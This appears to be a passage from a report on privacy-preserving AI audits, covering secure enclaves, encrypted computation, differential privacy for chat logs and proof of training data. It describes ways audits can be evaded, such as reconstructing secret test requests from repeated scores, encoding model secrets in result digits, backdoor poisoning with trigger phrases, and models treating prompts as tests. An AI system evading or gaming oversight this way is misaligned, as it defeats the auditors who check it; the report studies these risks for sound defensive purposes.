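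Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, describe this as a problem of mutual privacy, in which the auditor should not learn the developer's secrets and the developer should not learn the auditor's tests. In their definition, the problem is mutual if each side needs something the other wants to hide.

In the invented case, the auditor needs to test a model whose weights the developer wants to hide. The developer does not need to read the 10,000 requests, but it does need to know that the auditor is staying within the agreed limits and handling confidential material safely. The easiest way to check is to watch the auditor work, which could reveal the requests.

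Auditors may want to hide their methods as well as their questions. Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars recognised the official emissions test from signals such as speed and steering wheel position, then changed how the emission controls worked. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

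Most of the proposals that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed protect only the developer. In one, the developer reads and approves all the auditor's code. Two others use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs, but they assume the developer sees the whole audit. The methods that Casper and colleagues suggested for deeper access keep the weights on the developer's servers, so the auditor has to send the tests there. Some developers promise certain customers not to store their requests, but an auditor can't easily check whether they keep that promise. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and didn't use their fully private set.

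Secrecy can also limit what an audit finds. After METR audited one of its early models, Anthropic said that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known how they were working. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can tell the auditor more about the model without seeing the tests, even if the auditor sometimes rediscovers what the developer already knew. This is convincing for tests that an auditor wants to reuse for years. In a one-off inquiry, like the one at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, the auditor has less reason to keep its tests secret and more to gain from discussing them with the developer.

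### From contracts to sealed hardware

| Method | Where the model runs | What the developer sees | What the auditor sees | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site work under contract | Developer's machines | Requests and answers, if it looks | Whatever the contract allows | Each other's promises |
| Remote execution with approval | Developer's machines | The auditor's code and usually its tests | Approved results | That the developer runs the code honestly |
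| Secure enclave | Isolated hardware, often in a cloud | The code it approves, but not the tests | The code it approves and the results, but not the weights | The chip maker, the cloud company and the software inside |
| Multi-party computation | Machines of two or more parties | Sizes and timing of messages | The agreed result | That the parties follow the rules and, in some designs, do not collude |
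| Computation on encrypted data | Developer's machines | Encrypted requests | The answers | The cryptography, and that the developer uses the right model |

A contract is the cheapest method and the most flexible, because people in the same building can change the plan when they find something odd. But it doesn't physically stop anyone from breaking it. An engineer may log the requests without knowing they are confidential, and although a court can award damages, it can't make the test secret again. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who sees everything and passes on only what each side needs. Both sides would have to trust the intermediary, and the developer would have to give up some control.

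In remote execution, the auditor sends code to the developer, who reads it, approves it and returns the result. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 trial at Dailymotion, a French video platform. The trial used PySyft, free software from the nonprofit OpenMined. Dailymotion stored data on a secure server showing how strongly its algorithm recommended each video. It gave outside researchers invented data of the same form, which they used to write code to check whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion read the code and an explanation of it, then ran it on the real data. The researchers found, without seeing the real data, that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

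This avoided a long legal review, but it protected only the company. Dailymotion knew exactly what the researchers were looking for and could have refused. Beers and Toner acknowledge that owners could veto every question in the projects they describe, and they want laws that require companies to accept important research. OpenMined thanks their research centre for early funding and support, so they are not entirely independent. An auditor who tested the 1-in-1,000 claim this way would have to show the developer all 10,000 requests.

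A secure enclave is hardware that neither side can look inside, so each can send it encrypted files without revealing them to the other. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial by OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and AISI. The trial used public material instead of real secrets. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from a set of biology questions stood in for AISI's tests. A researcher wrote the code using mock versions of the model and questions, and each side read and signed it. The enclave then fetched GPT-2 and the five rows, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

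The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest writing, reading and approving code. (Beers and Toner put the run at "under two hours", so the two accounts may count different steps.) The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and enforce the agreement. But the researcher could see the model's full architecture (the number, size and type of its layers), which a company would want to hide. Anthropic could also read the test code, but not the questions.

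### A commercial model in an enclave

Tests of this kind had covered only small models when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026. On 27 August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had tested one of Google's commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave. AVERI used requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The requests came from a reserve that no model had ever processed and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test, using its own requests to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could see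 neither the requests nor the answers.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), who all work for organisations that took part, describe the procedure in *Double Blind Evals*. One side starts the enclave, which lets it switch the machine off but gives it no other privilege. Before uploading anything, each side asks the hardware for a signed hash of the software and checks that it matches the software they agreed on. Each then uploads its code and secret files and reviews the other's code. The program runs only after both have approved it.

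The code can itself contain secrets, which makes approval difficult. Google's program for running Gemini reveals how the model is built, but AVERI can't sensibly approve a program it can't read. Trask and colleagues propose that each side black out the sensitive parts of its code. Another program then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. These functions, such as adding two tables of numbers, cannot send data anywhere.

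Google could not fully do this for Gemini. The model depended on Google's own functions, and replacing them with public ones would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted that some of the code would go unchecked. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what software the enclave was running, and outsiders could not reproduce each build of the operating system to check it themselves. AVERI was therefore relying on Google to verify the enclave when Google also owned the model and ran the cloud. The set-up gives good protection against test requests accidentally slipping into training data, which may well be the more common danger, but weaker protection against a developer that intends to cheat.

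The pilot was also small by current standards. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas the weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of verification researchers, current enclaves are typically unsuitable for models of that size. A two-terabyte model would need at least 25 H100s, and engineers would have to encrypt the links between them. Even then, the timing of messages between chips might reveal something about the model's design.

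The enclave adds less than 5 percent to computing time. Trask and colleagues found that, as in 2024, the main delays came from legal agreements and code review. They hope people will eventually be able to rely on a simple sign, like the padlock in a web browser, instead of checking hashes and keys themselves.

### Computing on data that nobody can read

Two cryptographic methods remove the need for a trusted machine. In secure multi-party computation, each party splits its secrets into random-looking shares. Suppose the auditor's secret is 7, the developer's is 3, and only the last two digits of any sum are kept. The auditor splits 7 into 52 and 55, which add up to 107, and the developer splits 3 into 90 and 13, which add up to 103. One computer receives 52 and 90 and adds them to get 42. The other receives 55 and 13 and gets 68. Adding 42 and 68 gives 10, the sum of the two secrets, although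 neither computer received the 7 or the 3.

Addition is easy because each computer can do its part alone. Multiplying two secrets requires the computers to exchange messages and use random numbers prepared in advance, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for every token. Some of the model's other steps take many rounds of messages.

The other method is homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted numbers. The auditor encrypts a request, the developer runs the model on it without being able to read it, and only the auditor can decrypt the answer. After a limited number of successive multiplications, the computer has to refresh an encrypted number, which is slow. *Cerium* (2025) reports 5,890 refreshes for one request of 128 tokens to Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights.

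*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems that use these methods. The largest model anyone had run with full protection had 13 billion weights, a record set in 2024. The table gives times for a single token, and those for the two larger sizes are projections.

| Approach | 7–13 billion weights | 70 billion | 405 billion |
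|---|---|---|---|
| Two parties and a helper, without preparation | 23–38 seconds | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Three parties | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| Two parties, with some encrypted computation | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| Encrypted computation only, one request at a time | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

An unprotected model with 70 billion weights takes tens of milliseconds per token, so protection slows it by a factor of a thousand to a hundred thousand. The systems make different assumptions, so the rows are not a fair ranking. The fastest row, for example, leaves out the helper's preparation, which at 70 billion weights would require sending about 1.4 terabytes of keys for each query. Das and colleagues found only one pair among the 62 that could be compared directly.

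Encrypted computation has become much faster on recent chips. *Cerium* reports that Llama 3 8B took 62 seconds on eight H100s to process a 128-token request and produce the first token of its answer. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 25.3 seconds, also on eight H100s, with a different encrypted version of the calculation. Without encryption, one H100 needs about 0.03 seconds.

At 25.3 seconds each, the auditor's 10,000 requests would take about three days. That might be acceptable if the auditor only wanted to know whether each answer began with a refusal. At the three-party rate of 164 seconds per token, 10,000 complete answers of 200 tokens each would take about ten years. A thousand sets of machines could finish in four days, but they would add to the cost of the audit, and the model would still be small.

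The 62 systems have other problems besides speed. Most assume that every party follows the rules and only tries to learn what it can from the messages, which may not hold for a developer under audit. Many also replace difficult steps in the model with simpler approximations, so the auditor would be testing a slightly different model from the one customers use. The systems may also reveal the length of a request or the number of tokens, even if they keep the content secret.

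### Hiding only the answers

An auditor who mainly wants to protect the correct answers can use a hashed answer key, which takes much less computation. The auditor gives the developer the questions and a hash of each correct answer. The developer runs the test, hashes the model's answers and counts the matches. This could suit a test on weapons, where the answers may be more dangerous than the questions.

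A hash hides an answer only if nobody can guess it. For a multiple-choice question with four options, the developer can hash all four and see which one matches. If the answer is one of 100,000 known chemicals, an ordinary computer can try them all in about a second. The auditor can add a different random string to each answer before hashing it, so that the developer can't reuse one list of hashed guesses for the whole test. But the developer needs those strings to mark the test, so it can still guess the answer to each question separately. With a deliberately slow hash that takes one second, 100,000 guesses would take 28 hours on one processor, but less than two minutes on a thousand.

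Long answers are harder to guess, but a correct answer in slightly different words has a different hash and is marked wrong. The method therefore works only for answers that are hard to guess and have one correct form, such as an unpublished sequence of 40 DNA letters, which has about 10<sup>24</sup> possibilities. It can't help with the 1-in-1,000 claim, because many different texts would count as harmful and the developer would see all the requests anyway.

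### What leaves with the result

Private computation protects the inputs, but the result can still reveal secrets to whoever receives it. A single score reveals very little. If the enclave releases only the number of harmful answers among 10,000, the result has 10,001 possible values and carries about as much information as 13 yes-or-no answers. The developer would learn, for example, that its model failed six times, but not on which requests.

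A developer can learn much more from many scores if it chooses each new version of the model based on the last score. For example, it could submit a version that gives a harmful answer whenever a request begins with a letter from A to M and refuses everything else. The score would then equal the number of requests that begin with those letters. By halving the alphabet each time, the developer could find the first letter of a request in about five runs and the next letter in another five. With about 500 scores, it could reconstruct a request of 100 characters. A single run would be enough to count the requests that mention routers.

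The auditor's code can also leak the model's secrets to the auditor. An enclave guarantees that the approved code runs where nobody can watch it, but does not guarantee that the code is harmless. A program with access to the model could report a failure rate of 0.0006 followed by a dozen more digits that look like a rounding error but encode the number and width of the model's layers. Computers usually store such a figure in 64 bits. With one figure per run, stealing 8 billion weights of 16 bits each would take at least two billion runs, but a few facts about the architecture would fit into one. The approved list of functions does not prevent this, because simple arithmetic can hide one number inside another.

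The developer can reduce the risk by restricting the format of the result. It could allow only a whole number, or only a pass or fail, where a pass means the model failed at most four times. A pass would still support the claim, but a verifier who saw a fail would not know whether the model had failed five times or five thousand. Limiting the number of runs defeats the letter-by-letter attack, but it also keeps the auditor from following up a surprising result.

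Code review can catch a program that writes weights into its output, though a skilled programmer may disguise the leak. It takes the time of people who understand both the model and the test. It also shows the developer how the auditor grades answers, so the developer could train the model to stop just short of what the auditor counts as harmful.

Releasing only aggregate results is safer for the developer, but it hides the evidence that auditors need to check their own work. They can't reread flagged answers, look for signs that the model treated the prompts as a test, or find the kind of cheating that AISI caught in its run records. In the general scheme that Trask and colleagues describe, the evaluator receives only aggregate results. In the Gemini test, however, AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers themselves.

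If a claim is about a model's answers, showing those answers to the auditor should reveal little that the developer wants to keep secret. The auditor's program only has to send text to the model and receive text back, as a customer's would, so the developer could require it to run in a separate compartment with no access to the weights. Secrecy is harder to maintain when a test uses activations or word probabilities, because the auditor's program then has to handle some of the developer's secrets directly. That gives the developer good reason to restrict the program's output, but the auditor may need the restricted details to explain what the model is doing.

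## How can auditors study training data and user conversations without exposing people?

Conversation logs and training data contain private information about users and other people. Users tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs, and a training set copied from the web may include people's home addresses. The developer can't sign away these people's privacy in a contract, so an audit that uses such data has to protect their privacy too.

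Auditors can use training data to explain a good test result. If the invented developer's model refuses nearly all of the auditor's 10,000 requests, a search of the training data might find 9,000 of them there. Auditors can also check whether the developer filtered out attack code, as it says it did, and whether it copied private medical records. Tests of the finished model can't settle either question, because a model can learn from a document without ever repeating it.

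Auditors can learn from logs who uses a model, what they ask and which of them get harmful answers, whereas a test only shows how the model responds to requests the auditor chose. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) measured how wrong an audit can be when the auditor guesses wrongly about who the users are. They trained a model on Californian census data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. The shares of men and women it predicted to be high earners differed by 1 percentage point. Auditors who tested the same model on people from another state would have misjudged this gap by 13 percentage points on average.

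Deleting names from logs is not enough to protect users, since an age, a town and a rare disease may together identify someone. Even a count can reveal information about one person. If a developer reports 120 harmful conversations on Monday and 119 on Tuesday, after one user deleted her account, anyone who knows about the deletion can infer that she had one of the harmful conversations.

### Adding noise to a count

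Differential privacy prevents this kind of inference by adding random noise to results. A program *M* is differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

A smaller privacy budget, ε (epsilon), means stronger protection. At ε = 0.5, e<sup>ε</sup> is about 1.65, so including a person's data can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely. Theorists typically suggest values between 0.01 and about 1.1, but Apple has reported using 4 and 8, according to Garcia Bourrée and colleagues.

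The Laplace mechanism is the standard way to publish a count under this rule. It adds a random number *x* drawn with probability density (1/2*b*) e<sup>−|*x*|/*b*</sup>, a curve that peaks at zero and falls equally on both sides. The scale *b* equals Δ/ε, where Δ, the sensitivity, is the most that one person can change the count. Moving the centre of the curve by Δ changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e<sup>Δ/*b*</sup> = e<sup>ε</sup>, so the definition holds.

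Suppose an auditor is studying 10,000 conversations with a health chatbot, one from each user, and 120 of them contain harmful advice. One person can change the count by at most 1, so at ε = 0.5 the noise has a scale of 2. The published count will be off by 2 on average and will fall between 114 and 126 about 95 percent of the time. This error hardly matters, and if the conversations are a random sample from a larger set, it is much smaller than the sampling error, which makes the count uncertain by about 21 either way.

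The same noise matters more for small groups. Suppose 1,000 of the users are under 18, and 12 of the harmful conversations are theirs. Their true rate is 1.2 percent, the same as everyone else's, but the published count could easily be 6 or 18. An auditor might then report that the rate for children is 0.6 percent, half the true figure, or 1.8 percent, which is 50 percent too high.

The privacy budget also has to cover every question the auditor asks. If the auditor divides the same budget equally among 100 questions, each gets an ε of 0.005 and noise with a scale of 200. A true count of 120 could then be published as 500 or −300. A slightly weaker guarantee, which allows a one-in-a-million chance of a larger leak, would cut the average error to about 64, still more than half the count. The auditor can save budget by asking about groups that don't overlap. Each user belongs to only one age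 group, so a table of harmful conversations by age group uses no more of the budget than a single count. But an auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong usually needs to ask many overlapping questions.

The count needs more noise when one person can contribute many conversations, because removing that person changes the count by more. If a user can contribute up to 50 conversations, the scale rises from 2 to 100. Repeat users are common in real logs. Anthropic, for example, analysed about 400,000 sessions with its programming tool, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people. An auditor could cap each user at three conversations, which lowers the scale to 6, but this would undercount the heaviest users, who may be the most dependent on the chatbot or the most persistent attackers. Counting the people who received harmful advice, rather than the conversations containing it, brings the scale back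 to 2 and often answers the more important question.

### Records with noise, and invented records

Many auditors would prefer individual records, which they can analyse in ways they did not plan. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits to test how the form of the data affects the result. They trained one model to predict reoffending using the records of 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia, and another to predict public health insurance coverage using the records of 221,702 New Yorkers. They then checked both models for racial bias and compared each result with that of an audit that used complete data.

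| What the auditor receives | How accurate the audit was |
|---|---|
| Counts of right and wrong predictions for each group, with Laplace noise | Rarely misleading at ε = 0.05 with more than 5,000 people, or at ε = 0.5 with 1,000 |
| Individual records with the model's predictions | Reliable if the sample was large and complete |
| Individual records without predictions, so that the auditor has to rebuild the model | About as reliable for the same number of test records, but the parole audit needed about 160 percent more data |
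| Synthetic records | Understated or hid the disparities |

The simulated auditors sometimes drew the wrong conclusions from real records when the developer provided too few of them. When the true disparity was small, more than 10 percent of samples of 1,000 people and 25 percent of samples of 500 suggested bias against the wrong group. Missing data also caused errors. When 1 percent of the disadvantaged group's values were missing from the five most important columns, only 72 percent of estimates stayed within the full audit's margin of error, and only 25 percent did if the auditor also had to rebuild the model. Most of these errors changed the size of the estimated disparity but did not reverse the conclusion.

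A program can learn the statistical patterns in real data and generate synthetic records of invented people with similar patterns. Zaccour and colleagues tested four such generators. One, PrivBayes, produced data in which two racial groups appeared to be treated equally, regardless of how they were treated in the real data. The other three understated the difference. The researchers had created the largest disparities by reassigning people's race, so the experiment is better evidence that generators can hide bias than of how much they would hide in practice.

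P2NIA, a scheme proposed by Garcia Bourrée's group, got much better results from synthetic data. The developer runs its model on real records and releases an altered copy of them with the model's decisions attached. The researchers set their generators to preserve the relationships between the protected group, the true outcome and the decision, because the fairness measures use them. On two sets of census data, the scheme's estimates were much closer to the truth than those of an auditor who tested the model on made-up people. That comparison favors the scheme, because the auditor picked each attribute at random and so would have tested many implausible people. The main results also used ε = 10, a privacy setting at which one person's data can make a result up to 22,000 times as likely.

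The two studies are compatible, because synthetic data keeps the patterns its maker chooses. An auditor can use it to measure a disparity specified in advance, but may miss one that nobody thought of. Because the developer makes the data, a dishonest one could also make it look fair.

P2NIA can instead add noise to each real record, using a technique from surveys on embarrassing subjects. For a yes-or-no question at ε = 0.5, the program keeps the true answer 62 percent of the time and reverses it otherwise. Applied to the health chatbot, this would mark about 3,805 of the 10,000 conversations as harmful. The auditor knows how often answers are reversed and can correct for it, but the corrected figure would have a standard error of about 200, too large to detect the 120 real cases reliably. Laplace noise on the count would give a standard error of about 3. Noise on each record is therefore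 a poor choice for rare harms unless the auditor has far more records or accepts much weaker privacy. In the P2NIA experiments, noise on each record behaved more predictably than synthetic data on one dataset, but needed a larger ε to become accurate.

### Summaries written by AI

Judging whether a conversation was harmful requires reading it, and developers increasingly give this job to an AI model. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the company's system, Anthropic Insights. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers the same questions about each, such as what task the user is working on. The system tallies the answers to multiple-choice questions. It groups similar open-ended answers into clusters, drops clusters with too few conversations or users, and has Claude describe each of the rest. Researchers see the descriptions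 and numbers but never the conversations.

Anthropic uses the system for its own studies. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) drew on 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.51 percent of American conversations were about elections or voting and about 0.002 percent broke Anthropic's election rules. If the percentages refer to the whole sample, only about five conversations broke the rules, so the true rate could be a third as high or more than twice as high.

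Outsiders can't query the system themselves, but in 2026 Anthropic ran questions from groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, using about 250,000 conversations for each group. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company could review the results only for privacy, confidential information, misuse and accuracy, and that the groups could publish unflattering findings. The Stanford group found that over half of conversations involved consequential work, meaning it affects others or is hard to undo. Anthropic chose partners it already knew and paid for the runs. It also excluded conversations from business customers and from people who reach the model through their own software.

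For an auditor, the redactions would be a bigger problem than the choice of partners. Anthropic altered or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of each group's clusters, mainly those describing how users got around its safeguards. Publishing these clusters might help attackers, but they are the ones an auditor checking the 1-in-1,000 claim would most want to see.

The summaries are also unreliable for measuring how common something is. Anthropic warns its partners that Claude tends to find a problem in every conversation if the question asks for one, that descriptions exaggerate safety issues, and that two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure rates, but researchers still can't read the conversations to find Claude's mistakes. The three groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI,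 but some that worked well there produced misleading categories for conversations with Claude, whose users ask for different things.

Several imperfect filters protect the privacy of these summaries, but they offer no mathematical guarantee. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026) showed on their own copy of the system that an attacker who plants conversations can make a summary reveal another user's illness. The patients in the test were invented, and the attacker already knew each one's age, sex and five symptoms. With Claude models, the attack revealed the illness of 26 in 100 patients when there were 1,000 conversations, but only 2 in 100 when there were 100,000.

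Anthropic considers such an attack impractical, because outsiders don't learn the questions or the dates until the study is over, and few planted conversations would end up in the sample. It also gave the pilot's results to a team at Imperial College London for two weeks, and they could not identify anyone. Annamalai and colleagues object that this test did not include planted conversations. The attack looks hard to carry out on Anthropic's real traffic, but it would get easier if many outside researchers, or people who know them, learned the details of a study in advance.

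Google researchers have built an alternative with a formal guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, add noise when they group the conversations, when they count each group and when they count its keywords. An AI model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list, and a model then writes each summary from the group's most common keywords without seeing any conversation. The budgets of the three steps add up to the total ε. The guarantee covers one conversation, however, so for a user with 20 conversations the effective ε is 20 times as large. A summary also can't describe a new kind of harm that no keyword on the list covers. (Peter Kairouz, one of the researchers behind the attack on Anthropic's system, also worked on this one.)

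### Bringing the analysis to the data

A controlled research environment keeps real records in one secure place and lets researchers analyse them by remote execution, as in the Dailymotion trial. The best-known example is OpenSAFELY, which researchers at the University of Oxford and their partners built in 2020 to study the health records of patients in England. Researchers write their code using dummy data, and trained staff check the results for anything that could identify a patient. OpenSAFELY publishes the code and a log of every run, so outsiders can see whether a team ran twenty analyses and reported only one.

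This arrangement gives auditors exact results and lets them change their questions without using up a privacy budget each time. But patients have to rely on the people who check the results, and checking takes time. Auditors could also use this arrangement for training data, by sending in the 10,000 test requests and getting back only the number that appear in the training set.

Conversations are harder to handle this way than health records, which consist largely of standard codes. Experience with WildChat suggests that dummy conversations are a poor guide to real ones, so the auditor needs another way to learn how often the software misjudges a conversation. A few vetted people could read a random sample of several hundred in a secure room, under a duty of confidentiality, and release only the error rates. This exposes some users to a few strangers, but summaries and noisy counts can't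 replace it because they depend on someone having judged the conversations correctly. Someone other than the developer should also own the environment used for AI logs, because the developer could otherwise refuse awkward questions, as Dailymotion could have done.

### What researchers can demand in Europe

Anthropic's pilot was voluntary, but researchers have a legal right to some data under Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which applies to the largest online platforms and search engines. Article 40(12) covers data on a service's public pages. To get non-public data, researchers have to apply through a national regulator under Article 40(4). That provision came fully into effect only in October 2025, according to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026).

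The dispute over access to X's data shows how slowly even public data can reach researchers. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access, and found that it accepted only 4.7 percent of requests, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give one organisation access before the Hungarian elections. In July the Commission accepted X's promise of free access and faster decisions, but *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* (Samuel, 2026) cautions that only new applications will show whether X keeps that promise.

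Access to non-public data takes more steps. The regulator checks the researchers and their proposal and then sends the company a request, which the company can ask to change or challenge in court. Most of these companies have their European base in Ireland. As of the first half of 2026, the Irish regulator had not yet ordered any company to provide data and had reportedly rejected one application, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that by September the organisation AlgorithmWatch was using Article 40(4) to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries draw readers away from news sites.

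ChatGPT will come under Article 40 in January 2027. According to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, the Commission designated it a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, after OpenAI reported more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40(12) will be of little use for studying conversations, because they are private. Under Article 40(4), researchers could ask for them if the research concerns a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to minors or to mental health. But Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, and that it is unclear whether chats without a web search are covered. They think researchers could argue that the chat function is a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess.

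An auditor's right to see conversation logs is little use if the developer doesn't have them. Anthropic keeps conversations with its most capable models for 30 days because serious misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026). An annual audit would miss most of the year's conversations unless someone saved a sample each month. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system that stores some business customers' logs in their own cloud accounts. This protects the customers' secrets, but an auditor would have to ask each customer for access.

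### Is the data shown the data used?

All these methods start with data the developer supplies. A dishonest developer could leave the worst conversations out of the logs, or show the auditor a cleaner training set than the one it used.

An auditor can check whether a developer's logs are complete by planting conversations through ordinary accounts and looking for them in the logs later. If the developer deleted 5 percent of conversations at random, the chance that all 100 planted conversations would still be there is about 0.6 percent. To catch a developer who deletes only harmful conversations, the auditor would have to plant harmful ones.

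Researchers have tried to infer what was in a model's training data from the model itself. A membership test estimates whether a given document was in the training set, usually by measuring how well the model predicts its text, since models tend to predict text they were trained on better than new text. This is difficult with large language models because they train on trillions of words and process most documents only once or a few times. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tried several such tests on models whose training data is public and found that most barely beat guessing. Some tests had seemed to work mainly because the documents outside the training set were newer.

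Pooling weak signals from many documents in one source works better. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to determine whether a model had trained on a whole collection. The auditor needs similar documents that were certainly not in the training set, which can be hard to find. Reciting a long and unusual passage, as several models did with SWE-bench Verified, is strong evidence that a model trained on the text, but the auditor learns very little if the model fails to recite it.

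In a proof-of-training-data protocol, the developer provides evidence of which data it used to train a model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer record the training run, including the data in order, the code, the random choices and copies of the weights saved along the way. The developer publishes hashes of this record so that any later change can be detected. A verifier can then repeat parts of the training, or use a check that needs less computation and relies on the model usually predicting text best just after training on it. If a saved copy shows no such improvement on the data it was supposedly just trained on, the record is probably false. In experiments with small models, these checks caught many kinds of forgery, such as records that listed data the developer had not used.

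Small additions are much harder to catch. The check that needs less computing tests whether the declared data was used, so a developer who used all of it and added a little more would pass. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 documents were enough to make models of up to 13 billion weights produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data. If a developer put them all into one short stretch of training and the verifier repeated a random 1 percent of the run, the verifier would have about a 1 in 100 chance of repeating that stretch. Ordinary tests of the finished model would probably miss the fault too, because the auditor would have to guess the trigger phrase.

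## How can secure hardware prove that an audit was run as stated?

Proving how a developer trained a model is hard, partly because training can take months and occupy thousands of chips. A test of the finished model is much easier to record because it may take an hour on one machine. In the Gemini trial, a secure enclave kept each side's secrets from the other. The same hardware can also sign a statement of what it ran, which a verifier can check later instead of taking the developer's or the auditor's word.

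### From start-up to a signed statement

Suppose the developer and auditor agree to use an enclave on a cloud company's machine. Neither wants to send secrets before knowing exactly which software will receive them. They can find out in five steps.

1. The cloud company starts the enclave from an image, a file that contains an operating system and the program that will run the test. The hardware hashes each piece of software before running it and combines the hashes into a single value, the measurement.
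2. The program generates a pair of keys inside the enclave. Anyone can encrypt a file with the public key, but decrypting it takes the private key, which never leaves the enclave.
3. The hardware signs a statement containing the measurement, the public key and a random number that the auditor has just sent. This signed statement is the attestation.
4. The auditor checks the signature using the manufacturer's public key and compares the measurement with the value for the agreed software.
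5. If both are right, the auditor encrypts the requests for the enclave and sends them. The developer makes the same checks and sends the encrypted weights.

To combine the hashes, the hardware typically updates the measurement *m* for each new piece of software *s* by the rule

*m*<sub>new</sub> = H(*m*<sub>old</sub> ‖ H(*s*))

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so software that loads late can't remove the trace of something that loaded before it.

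The random number stops anyone from passing off an old attestation as new. The signed statement must include the public key because otherwise the cloud company could forward a genuine measurement with its own key and read everything the auditor sent.

This works only if nobody can copy the hardware's signing key. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company fuses a private key into each of its recent graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic, and never exposes it to software or to the machine's owner. An enclave for a large model combines such GPUs with a protected part of an ordinary processor (CPU). NVIDIA runs a service that checks signed evidence from both against reference values, and Intel (2026) documents a similar joint check. In one of NVIDIA's designs, a key server releases the key that decrypts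 the model only after this check succeeds.

The auditor still has to know which software a measurement corresponds to. The usual solution is to publish the source code and build instructions, so that anyone can rebuild the image and check whether its measurement matches.

### What an attestation proves

The hardware measures the software it loads at start-up. The weights and the requests arrive later, so the program has to hash them itself and request a second signature that covers the hashes. The evidence about the model is therefore indirect. The hardware's signature shows which program ran, and someone who has read that program can confirm that it hashes the weights it uses. If a bug made the program hash one file and run another, the signature would still be valid.

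With all the hashes in place, an attestation proves that this program, run on this model and these requests, gave this result. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) separates this from whether the program does what people wanted and whether its input was right. If the auditor's marking software misses harmful answers, or the requests are too blunt to elicit them, the enclave will still sign the misleading count.

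Tool use leaves another gap in what the hardware can prove. If the model searches the web during the test, the enclave can at best show which site the program contacted. In Allen and colleagues' example, trusted hardware can show that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it was raining.

Nor does the hash of the weights show that customers get the same model, unless the answers they receive are signed too.

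### Linking the audit to the answers users get

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, University of Cambridge, 2025) presents the most complete published design for an audit of this kind. The design uses up to three enclaves in sequence and connects them by hashes.

| Stage | What the enclave receives | What it signs | How it connects to the other stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation (optional) | The full model | Hashes of the full model and of a compressed copy | The hash of the compressed copy identifies the model for the audit |
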